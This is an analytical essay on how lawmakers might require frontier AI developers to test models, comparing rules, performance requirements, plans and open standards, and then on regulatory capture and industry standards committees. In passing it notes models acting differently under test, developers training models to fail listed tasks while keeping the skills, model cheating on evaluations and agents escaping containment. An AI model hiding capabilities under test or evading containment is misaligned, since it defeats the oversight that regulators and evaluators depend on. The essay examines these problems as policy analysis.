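Lawmakers can also set a performance requirement, which specifies a result and lets firms choose how to achieve it. An early example is the Code of Hammurabi, which required shipbuilders to make a ship "tight". Performance requirements can differ greatly in how specific they are. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) gives the example of plants beside a railway. A regulator might require the railway to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or it might require the railway to keep them at least three feet from the track. In Kaplow's terms, the three-foot limit is a rule, while the first requirement is close to an open standard because an inspector has to judge afterwards what counts as a hazard.

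An inspector can check the three feet with a tape measure. Before a model is released, nobody can measure how many cyberattacks it will make possible, so the regulator has to rely on a test to predict this. Whoever designs the test therefore largely decides what the requirement means. The regulator could specify the prediction method in detail, but this can take away much of the freedom that a performance requirement was supposed to give firms. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of nuclear plants, where strict instructions for computer simulations can have this effect.

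Firms that know a test in advance can game it, as engine makers have done. In the 1990s, manufacturers programmed diesel truck engines to run cleanly under official emissions test conditions and to save fuel on the road, where they polluted more. The US Environmental Protection Agency sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then the largest settlement the agency had collected in an enforcement action, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, recounts how Volkswagen later used the same trick in cars to evade the limit on nitrogen oxides for seven years.

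The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) compares Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests with schools that drill pupils for exams at the expense of deeper learning. American law prohibited "defeat devices" in cars, so Volkswagen broke an explicit ban as well as missing the purpose of the emissions limit. A further problem for AI testing is that a model may behave differently under test even if nobody at the company programmed it to.

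### Requiring a plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a form of law for hazards that regulators can't easily measure or control with one set of instructions. Each firm must identify its own hazards, choose ways to control them, check that the controls work and fix those that don't. Regulators judge the planning, and in most versions they also check whether the firm follows its plan. This approach suits industries whose firms differ greatly or whose technology keeps changing. Frontier AI fits this description well, since the outcomes that matter most are rare disasters and the technology changes every few months.

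In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued a requirement of this kind for meat and poultry plants. Each plant must map its process from delivery to dispatch, identify the points at which it can control contamination, set a limit for each and keep records. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. Yet Coglianese and Lazer also report that *Salmonella* in the meat the department sampled fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product.

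Even incomplete plans may have made the plants more careful. But the department had also set limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so the plans may not explain all of the improvement. More importantly for AI, the department could sample meat to see whether the plans were working, while a regulator of AI developers has no comparable count of disasters avoided. It could find that every developer had an impressive plan and followed it, and still not know whether the public was safer.

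A firm that must carry out whatever its plan recommends also has a reason not to look hard for problems. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it. The firm would spend up to $100,000 on planning. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard that the regulator forces it to fix for $2 million, the expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. If the law requires planning, the firm can still do it superficially. An AI developer has the same incentive when a high test score would oblige it to add expensive safeguards, because thorough elicitation costs money and makes a high score more likely.

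Regulators can approve safety plans before firms use them. Canada did this for fish processors, but the US Food and Drug Administration had many sites and few inspectors, so it reviewed plans only after firms had started using them. Frontier AI has so few developers that the number of plans would not be an obstacle, but regulators might lack the expertise to assess them. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good.

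### One duty, written four ways

As an example, the table shows four ways to require a developer to test how useful a model is for cyberattacks. The wording and numbers are invented.

| Form | What the developer must do | Who decides what the test is, and when | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Run the 200 hacking tasks in the official list, with the tools and time given there. If the model completes more than 60, add the listed safeguards before release. | The legislature or an agency, before developers act | Public hearings and consultations |
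| Performance requirement | By any means, ensure that novices with the model break into a test network at most 5 percentage points more often than novices without it. | The regulator sets the result in advance; whoever designs the trial settles the details before release | A public consultation on the result, then technical meetings on the trial |
| Management-based duty | Publish a plan for finding and reducing the model's usefulness in cyberattacks, and follow it. | The developer, when it writes or revises the plan, subject to any review by the regulator | The developer's offices, and sometimes the regulator's |
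| Open standard | Take reasonable care to find out whether the model could substantially help attackers, and act on the result. | The developer provisionally, before release; a regulator, judge or jury afterwards | Internal meetings, then settlement talks or a court |

A developer could satisfy the rule by training its model to fail the 200 listed tasks while leaving the same skills intact for other targets. It could also release the model with the modest tools used in the test, then sell better ones a week later. Officials could keep the tasks secret to prevent the first trick, but then researchers outside government would find it hard to check whether the tasks were good. Even an honest developer might pass with a model that excels at a kind of attack nobody had thought of when officials wrote the list.

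The trial is the weak point of the performance requirement. A developer that runs its own trial can recruit novices with little motivation and give them a single afternoon. It can also block only the few methods that work on the test network. A trial with novices also doesn't measure how much a model helps professional criminals, who may be the greater danger. The regulator could specify the participants, the hours and the network, but each detail would make the requirement more like the rule and give it more of the rule's weaknesses.

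A developer that has to write a plan can set an alarm level so high that no model will reach it for years, or promise further tests "where appropriate", and still follow the plan exactly. If a model approaches the alarm level, the developer can revise the plan before the model reaches it, unless the law restricts revisions. A sincere developer with a demanding plan has more commitments it could fail to meet, so fines for departing from the plan (up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, as Kodama and Chen note) may encourage less demanding plans.

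The open standard has no fixed test to beat, so a developer can evade it by building a paper record that looks careful. It can run the tests its rivals run, commission a reassuring report from a consultant and keep minutes that show concern, while avoiding the one experiment whose result would look terrible in court. If someone sues and the case does not settle, that record might well persuade a judge five years later.

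Combining these forms helps because each can fail with a different kind of developer. A compulsory test makes developers check for problems they would rather ignore, and a general duty of care requires them to look beyond the official list of tests. The Department of Agriculture combined plans with limits on bacteria for a similar reason. Laboratory tests covered only a few samples, and some meat had to leave the plant before the results came back.

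### When to leave the law open

The best argument for open standards is that little is known about how to test AI. A legislature that had written a 50-hour threshold into law would have been guessing, since METR's estimates for Sol were above or below 50 hours depending on how METR scored cheating. Firms might then have focused on the official measure and stopped looking for a better one. Coglianese and Lazer warn of a similar effect when the law requires firms to install a particular technology, which can discourage them from seeking alternatives.

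An open standard also covers dangers that its drafters did not foresee. A list of containment measures written before the Hugging Face break-in could easily have failed to address agents that set up their own message board, but a duty of reasonable care applies to them without an amendment. Open standards are also harder to game than a published list of tasks, because a developer cannot train a model to beat a test that a court will choose three years later.

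The cheating example also supports the case for rules. To make a 50-hour threshold usable, lawmakers would have had to specify how testers should count cheating before anyone knew which company would benefit. Developers would have known the method before they spent money on a model. The law would have treated two models with the same recorded performance the same way, regardless of how good each company's lawyers were. An inspector could have checked compliance without hiring experts to debate what was reasonable.

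Rules also make bargaining easier to see. If a draft allows a model to complete 40 of the listed tasks and the final version allows 60, a journalist can ask who wanted the change. An agency can still give in to industry when it writes a rule, but critics can see the number and challenge it. A developer that reads "reasonable care" a little more loosely each year is making the same kind of concession to itself, and there may be no record of it.

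For now, it seems better to set rules for procedure but leave some freedom in the choice of capability tests, because a bad test written into law could do harm for years. Lawmakers do not need a mature science of evaluation to require developers to keep records, publish how they scored cheating or give outside testers a minimum number of days. A developer could still comply grudgingly, but it would have less room to wait for a result before deciding which procedures were adequate.

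### Who is present when the decision comes

When a rule is vague, people decide later what it requires. Under a duty of reasonable care, the developer's safety staff, product managers, lawyers and executives usually decide first, at a meeting before release. The developer may then exchange letters with a regulator. A trial would be more public, and witnesses would testify under oath, but few decisions about testing ever reach one, and the developer's own interpretation usually stands.

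Regulators can act as a check on firms only if they are able to disagree with them. Coglianese and Lazer warn that imprecise criteria for plans make some inspectors more likely to serve the firms they inspect and use the ambiguity in the firms' favour. A company could then gain influence by persuading one official that its plan is "appropriate", without having to persuade a legislature to weaken the law.

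*From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that democratic governments should have a say in the development of frontier AI because its effects on society could be so large. A legislature that requires "adequate" testing exercises only part of that say, because it leaves others to decide when developers have tested enough.

Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should give evaluators adequate time with a model before release, and Kodama and Chen note that the code recommends at least 20 business days. Because this is only a recommendation, a developer that allowed four days, the time SecureBio had with Astra, could still argue that four were adequate. It would make that argument to officials of the European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models. The evaluators might be able to give their own account, but a hospital worried about cyberattacks would have no obvious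 way to take part.

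## Influence, capture and loudness

A developer that tells an official that four days of outside testing is enough is trying to influence the official. This isn't improper, and the developer may be right. People who say AI companies have "captured" safety rules usually mean something worse, but they use the word for activities that work in quite different ways.

Suppose an agency plans to require 20 days of outside testing before each release, and a developer wants 5. The developer lobbies when it asks officials for the lower number, directly or through a trade association. It supplies expertise when it shows them how long past tests took. It sets the agenda if it limits the discussion from the start to the number of days, so that nobody asks whether testers should also see the model's internal reasoning. It can threaten to keep its models out of the country. Sam Altman came close to this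 in May 2023, when he said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, though he backed down within days. The developer can also apply public pressure by asking customers to write to their representatives, and its opponents can apply it too, through open letters and interviews.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. If the agency settles on 5 days because the developer's records show that testers finish in 4, the developer influenced the rule, but this was not regulatory capture. If the agency settles on 5 because it has no staff to supervise a longer testing period, the rule may be bad, but the industry did not cause it.

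### Why a few companies out-organise the public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In an invented example, a weaker testing rule would save each of five developers $20 million and cost each of 100 million citizens $2 in added risk. The public would lose $200 million, twice what the developers would gain. If a campaign for or against the rule costs $5 million, any one developer could pay for a winning campaign alone and still come out $15 million ahead. A citizen who gave even $2 to the opposing campaign would barely change its chances, and would benefit from a victory without giving anything, so only the developers campaign.

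Olson knew that large groups do sometimes organise. A trade union can offer services to members only, which gives people a private reason to join. A rich donor can also pay for a campaign on the public's behalf, as donors have done for several AI safety organisations.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied this to regulation. According to ProMarket (2021), which the university's Stigler Center publishes, he took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers are better at acting together. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them. Unlike a company, the state can compel people, and an industry can use that power to keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion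 a year. That was roughly $25 per person, so few people had reason to study it. Refiners preferred the quota to a cash subsidy because they would have had to share the cash with every newcomer.

Stigler also tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits protected roads, but railways also wanted them, because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. If the railways influenced the limits, states with short rail hauls should have had the lowest ones. For four-wheel trucks, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles in a state's average rail haul. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

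But Stigler also found higher limits for four-wheel trucks in states with better roads, which is what a legislature worried only about road damage would have chosen. His figures are consistent with limits set to serve the railways and with limits set to serve the public. A testing rule for AI could likewise help some companies against others and still have a good safety reason.

Stigler's theory is now nearly synonymous with "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used that phrase in his article. A critical essay in ProMarket lists his phrase "as a rule" as the first of five core weaknesses, because it claims too much. His own data also show that the biggest firms don't always do best. The oil quotas gave the smallest refineries 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small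 firms had more political influence than their output would suggest.

### Influence without a bargain

Olson and Stigler describe groups that know what they want and organise to get it, but influence can also build up without a plan. Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how companies can come to dominate a regulation by sending an American agency more information than others can handle. The agency has to consider everything it receives, and nobody has to keep a submission short. As the file grows, groups with little money can no longer afford to read it and drop out, so the agency hears mainly from the companies that can keep going. This can happen even if officials are determined to resist and no company intends it. Wagner developed the argument from rules on pollution and toxic substances, but she expects the problem wherever the issues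 are technical and hard to explain to donors and the press, as those in AI testing are.

Recent evidence on AI only partly supports her. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil-society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. The researchers conclude that public comments alone do not seem to be a way to overwhelm regulators with expertise.

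This is a weaker test of Wagner's argument than it seems. She is worried about volume, but Tran and colleagues held comment length constant and excluded reports attached to comments. They also had no record of calls and meetings. Their results do undermine the idea that businesses provide the best-documented evidence, at least in public. A company may know more about its models than anyone else and still choose not to put that knowledge in writing.

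Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook. James Kwak, a legal scholar, called this cultural capture in a 2013 essay on the financial crisis. He argued that regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they identify with, people of higher status, and people they know socially. A bank regulator who had studied with bankers and wanted their respect could adopt their view of risk without any bribe or promise of a job. Someone who relied on the same bankers for information would find this influence hard to notice.

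Something similar can happen in courts, as the sociologist Lauren Edelman showed for American discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employment discrimination but did not say what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to other firms as protection against lawsuits, and soon most large employers had them. Judges then began to treat the procedures as signs of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman and her colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference had grown. It was most likely when the claimant had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly.

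Judges in AI cases will face the same difficulty, because they can see a developer's safety framework, advisory group and long system card but not how careful it was. If most developers have all three, a court may come to regard them as reasonable care, even if the tests behind them are poor. But written policies can also work against a company. In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, California accuses OpenAI of violating its own policies, so a judge in that case would have reason to check what the company actually did.

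### What specialists report about AI companies

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, the interviewer showed the person a list of ways to influence policy and asked what was missing and which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

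| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies promote their own safety policies as a model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Researchers need the companies' money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold technical details and publicise flattering ones |
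| Status | 7 | Politicians like to be near well-known executives |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm offers money to candidates who oppose regulation |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies comment on a single government framework |

Agenda-setting is especially relevant to testing. One interviewee complained that companies choose measures that are poor proxies for the harm. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. In AI testing, those details include elicitation and the scoring of cheating.

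Most interviewees nevertheless did not believe that American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly about weak rules or no rules, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors.

The table shows how many interviews each channel came up in, not how well the channel works. Someone who attended the dinners can describe them but can't know what the officials would have decided without them. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also took place before any American law on frontier AI was in force, so they provide little evidence of how companies influence enforcement.

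In a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count influence in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. The list includes lobbying, sponsoring conferences and exaggerating what a technology can do, so an instance need not have changed any policy. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers of each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

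Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure how much capture there is. Their list is a useful guide to what to look for, but news reports are an odd place to measure influence, because a company may have the most influence on questions that journalists ignore.

### Do the loud win?

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made that argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, which matter a great deal to managers but interest few voters. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, and Culpepper's explanation was low salience, meaning that the public and politicians paid the issue little attention. Politicians gain few votes by mastering takeover law, so they defer to people who seem to understand it, and journalists tend to repeat the managers' account for the same reason. By contrast,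 voters were angry about executive pay, so politicians had something to gain by opposing business, and expertise counted for less.

If Culpepper is right, a loud company is often one that can no longer get its way quietly. Developers would then probably have the most influence over questions such as how to count a model's refusals, and less over whether a chatbot may talk to children about suicide.

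The summer of 2026 offers a rough test of whether publicity changes how AI is tested, because the attack on Hugging Face introduced AI testing to people who had never heard of it. Of that year's public episodes, OpenAI's decision in August to rewrite its safety framework has the clearest link to testing criteria. But publicity may not have been the reason. Within the same few weeks, OpenAI also learned that its containment did not work, had lawsuits to fear, and had a model, Astra, approaching the Critical rating. Any of these could have led it to revise the framework.

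On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The essay led to a promise about testing almost at once, but Amodei runs one of the companies and did not need to persuade a government or the public to get it. The promise concerns who may watch the tests, and an evaluator inside Anthropic still has to decide which tests are enough.

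Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord. Its promise of outside scrutiny resembles Amodei's first proposal, and his essay may have made that promise easier to agree on, though the companies and the White House may already have been discussing something similar. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and scientists published an open letter in October, too late to have influenced the accord. Both letters added to the public pressure, but a call to slow down doesn't settle which tests a developer must run or what score should cause alarm, however many people sign it.

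The influence of money is harder to trace. Birhane and colleagues cite reports of a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Such a fund can influence legislators without giving them money, if they decide not to introduce a bill for fear of facing a well-financed opponent. A bill that nobody introduces leaves no record, so the lack of a visible link between campaign money and testing criteria is weak evidence that no link exists.

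These events fit Culpepper's account moderately well. The public argument was about pauses and outside oversight, and the companies made promises on those issues. Developers kept control of the scoring rules and alarm levels, which few people were discussing. But the managers in Culpepper's account preferred to avoid attention, whereas Amodei sought it and asked for more oversight of his own company. He may have been frightened by what he had seen, or he may have wanted to shape rules that he expected anyway, and the order of events is consistent with both.

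### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

Many critics suspect that AI companies warn about danger because safety rules would protect them from competition. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel" (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of the calls for a slower pace "very suspicious". The calls came as Chinese companies were undercutting American ones with open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves.

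Rules can have this effect whatever their supporters intend. A $5 million testing programme takes 0.05% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, but half if it is $10 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how large firms can bear the costs of drug trials and of the American banking reforms of 2010 much more easily than small ones, though the economist Sam Peltzman accepted that such rules may make people safer on balance. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technologies to general law, such as negligence law, because large technology companies are likely to shape any special rules. That would avoid their influence over special rules, but it would leave the courts dependent on evidence from the same companies.

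Von Thun and Loke both believe that the companies' safety concerns are genuine, and the history supports them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, well before cheap Chinese models became a serious commercial threat. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, and that many other groups could try to sway an AI regulator, including lawyers, doctors and media companies whose income AI threatens. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the worry about barriers to entry made no sense for models that cost a billion dollars to train, since that cost already keeps small firms out.

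That last reply works better against new rivals that want to train frontier models than against open-weight developers that already do. Suppose a law lets a company release a dangerous model if it monitors every user. A company that sells access through its own servers can do that, but one that lets people download the model can't. The rule may still be justified, because people can strip the refusals out of a downloaded model, but it would also remove a competitor. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that rivals have to match them. This seems the most plausible form of the charge for testing, because a developer can benefit just by persuading legislators that its own test suite is the sensible one, without exaggerating any danger.

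Others argue the opposite, that safety campaigners have too much influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute. Critics said the network drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. This complaint about agenda-setting deserves the same scrutiny as complaints about companies. Frontier developers test much more closely for biological weapons and cyberattacks than for other harms, which is roughly what this network would have wanted.

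Defenders of the donors can point out that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, and that technology companies have also helped pay for congressional staff. Donors also don't earn more when a model passes a test. But one adviser who helps write the first draft of a bill may achieve more than fifty lobbyists who try to change it later, and donors are no more answerable to voters than companies are. Whether donors have too much influence depends partly on whether catastrophic risks deserve the attention, which the two sides dispute.

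### Telling influence from being right

A critic who claims that a company captured a testing rule needs separate evidence that the company changed the rule and that the change made the public worse off. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, considers the 2010 BP oil spill a clear case, because the public was obviously left unprotected and the industry had considerable influence over the agency. AI testing has few cases like that. Companies' support for a rule is not enough to show capture, since the rule may be a good one.

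Dated drafts and records of meetings would help show who changed a rule. If the required period of outside testing fell from 20 days to 5 in the draft written after officials met a developer, there would be reason to ask about the developer's role in the change. A mention of someone's comment in the final document is much weaker evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

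To find out whether the rule was right, people would have to judge it regardless of who proposed it. Experts with no stake in the result could compare two testing methods without knowing which company favoured which, and researchers could later check which method had given warning of real failures. It also helps if testers fix their method in advance. METR was already counting cheating as failure before it tested Sol, so nobody can say it chose that method to make Sol look weaker.

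A company's own record is another clue to whether it is sincere. It probably is if it supports a test that its models fail, or keeps supporting a rule after the rule starts to hurt its sales. It could still be mistaken, and a company that supports only tests its models pass could be right. When developers set their own thresholds, outsiders seldom have enough evidence to judge their sincerity. OpenAI has explained why it treats a score of 31% on the virology test as alarming, but outsiders would need records of its internal discussions to know whether its staff had argued for a lower number.

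## Safety codes written by industry committees

Outsiders could judge a developer's threshold more easily if the developer had to defend it to rivals, customers and insurers before anyone adopted it. Older industries have worked roughly this way for more than a century. Their committees write technical standards, which specify a product, process or test method. Legislators who want something to be safe often cite these standards instead of writing their own. European committees are now drafting such standards for AI.

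### How a committee reaches a standard

In the United States, private organisations write most technical standards, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that follow its procedures. An accredited organisation must admit anyone the standard would directly affect. It sorts committee members into categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. For safety standards, ANSI's usual test of "balance" is that no category holds more than a third of the seats.

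ANSI defines consensus as more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. The committee must consider every objection and try to resolve it, and a member who still disagrees can appeal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, looks for general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest. These definitions leave room for dispute. EC&M's *NEC survives ANSI appeal* describes a dispute over the American electrical code in which the losing side complained that the code's publisher had never addressed what consensus was.

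Balance also depends on who defines the categories. A committee on AI testing could have five developers, five firms that build products on their models, and five evaluators and academics, so that no category holds more than a third of the seats. But if the product firms want new models quickly, they may side with the developers, and together the two groups hold two-thirds of the seats. An evaluator that relies on developers for contracts may vote with them too.

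Most committee members are volunteers, and they or their employers pay for their attendance. If a committee meets four times a year for three years, and each meeting costs a member $7,000 in travel and working time, a seat costs $84,000. A large company will pay that for a say in the rules of its own market, but a small campaign group may have to give up a member of staff to afford it. ANSI tells organisations to avoid undue financial barriers, but nobody has to pay for a small group's travel.

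A committee's standard gains legal force only when a law or contract cites it, though an insurer can achieve much the same by refusing to cover anyone who ignores it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Duties of Board of Boiler Rules* (2021) lets a state board write its own rules for boilers or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization". The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules took the second option in *Power Boilers*, which adopts the 2019 edition of an engineering society's code. When the engineers revise the code, the board can decide whether to follow. A 1957 bill in the Maine Legislature proposed that the state's rules conform "as nearly as practicable" to the same code and its amendments. A legislature that ties its rules to future amendments lets a private committee write part of its future law, though the Maine bill kept a public hearing and gave manufacturers six months'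 notice of stricter construction rules.

### Steam boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the boiler code, which is probably the best example of what committees can achieve. In the nineteenth century no American state had a legal code for boilers, so owners largely decided for themselves how much pressure was safe. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, cites an insurer's count of 170 explosions in the United States in the previous year, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Munich Re, which now owns that insurer, says factory owners assumed their boilers would explode and kill a worker or two.

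Boiler inspectors were at work well before there were boiler laws. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (c. 1916) traces the business to a Manchester association that began inspecting boilers in 1855, the year after a disastrous explosion. The association offered no insurance, but a competitor soon combined insurance with inspection, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to America in 1866. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a similar association in Germany, founded by more than 20 businessmen after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865. The association grew into the first of the TÜV inspection companies.

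Boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. In 1915, their inspectors found 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous. Fitch argues that an insurer that skimped on inspection would lose the savings to claims. An auditor who misses a problem may lose a client or a reputation, but a boiler insurer also had to pay for the damage. At first, policies covered only the boiler, machinery and buildings, so insurers paid nothing for a worker's death. Insurers later extended their policies to cover owners' liability for deaths and injuries, and state compensation laws then made large claims more likely.

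Most locomotive boilers were uninsured, and their accident record was very bad. The federal government then required its approval for their design, construction and inspection, and Fitch reports that explosions fell noticeably within a year or two.

In March 1905 an old back-up boiler in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, the disaster prompted the state to set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules to write a boiler law. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* says instead that the society assembled the board. As more states passed boiler laws, manufacturers had to satisfy each of them. Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps on it and little room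 for more.

Many manufacturers therefore wanted a single code, even a fairly strict one. Edward Meier, who was ASME's president and the head of a boiler company, proposed one in 1911. The committee's chairman had served on the Massachusetts board, and its other members were two boiler makers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer, two professors and another engineer. Brennan lists nobody who represented the workers who stood next to boilers or the factories that bought them.

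The committee published its code in 1915, in an edition dated 1914. Its central formula gives the highest pressure at which an owner may run a boiler:

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

S is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the plate's, and R is the radius of the drum. Without F, the formula gives the pressure at which the drum should burst. A drum with a radius of 30 inches, made of half-inch steel plate that fails at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with a joint 80% as strong as the plate, should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch. F is the factor of safety, which the committee set at 5 for new boilers, so the owner may run this drum at up to about 147 pounds per square inch.

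Engineers could test S in a laboratory and measure t with a gauge. F was a judgement about how much margin people deserved, and the committee published it, so anyone could dispute it. Later committees lowered it to 4 and then to 3.5. OpenAI's alarm level for the virology test is also a judgement, but nobody knows the score at which a model would enable an attack, so the size of the margin is unknown.

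The industry was divided. Some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted different inspection rules. John Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, attacked the campaign for state control of boiler design and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. Despite this opposition, ASME reports that 49 states and every Canadian province had adopted parts of the code by law by the early 2000s. Some public bodies also included workers on their boiler committees and boards. When California's Industrial Accident Commission drafted boiler orders, its committees had seats for unions of boilermakers and steam engineers, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Board of boiler rules* now reserves one of the state board's five seats for an operating engineer.

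ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding. It is hard to say how much the code itself improved safety, because steel had replaced wrought iron and insurers had been inspecting boilers for decades. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of steamboats on America's western rivers, found that their boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the start. An 1852 federal law sharply reduced explosions at first, but an 1838 law did not, and government research on boilers may have improved safety more than either law. Factory boilers were a separate industry, but their makers were also learning to build safer boilers.

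### Steel conduit against plastic

The National Fire Protection Association, whose members include manufacturers, insurers, firefighters and doctors, writes the electrical code. Many state and local governments adopt it with few changes. According to Quimbee's summary of *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, many contractors and inspectors reject products that do not meet the code.

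Around 1980 almost all electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, was steel. Indian Head's Carlon division wanted the code to approve a plastic version that was cheaper and easier to bend. Steel makers said that burning plastic could give off toxic fumes. The code had no agreed test for weighing that danger against the advantages. One of the association's expert panels backed the plastic conduit, but the members still had to vote on it at the annual meeting, and anyone who paid to join could vote.

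Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, recruited people to attend the meeting and vote against plastic conduit. Its lawyer conceded at the U.S. Supreme Court that the recruits included executives, employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Allied and other steel companies brought 230 voters in all, and plastic conduit lost by 394 to 390. Without those votes, it would have won by 390 to 164. The steel companies had spent just over $100,000 on memberships and travel, or roughly $435 a vote. When Carlon appealed, the association's board replied that Allied had got round the rules but had not broken them.

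Carlon sued under antitrust law. The jury awarded it $3.8 million, as Judge Lumbard of the federal appeals court noted, and the law triples such awards. Allied argued that companies may lobby a government for selfish reasons, and that influencing a code which governments adopt is much the same. The federal government and more than 20 states, the supposed targets of this lobbying, filed briefs against Allied. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the defence by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). Allied could have argued for steel with evidence, but it was not immune when it packed a private association with people who shared its financial interest.

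The jury found that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but this did not excuse its method. It also found that the vote was a substantial factor but had not settled the matter, because Carlon still had a full appeal. Later editions of the code approved plastic conduit, at first for low buildings. The association has since required people to be members for 180 days before they can vote, which makes last-minute recruitment harder.

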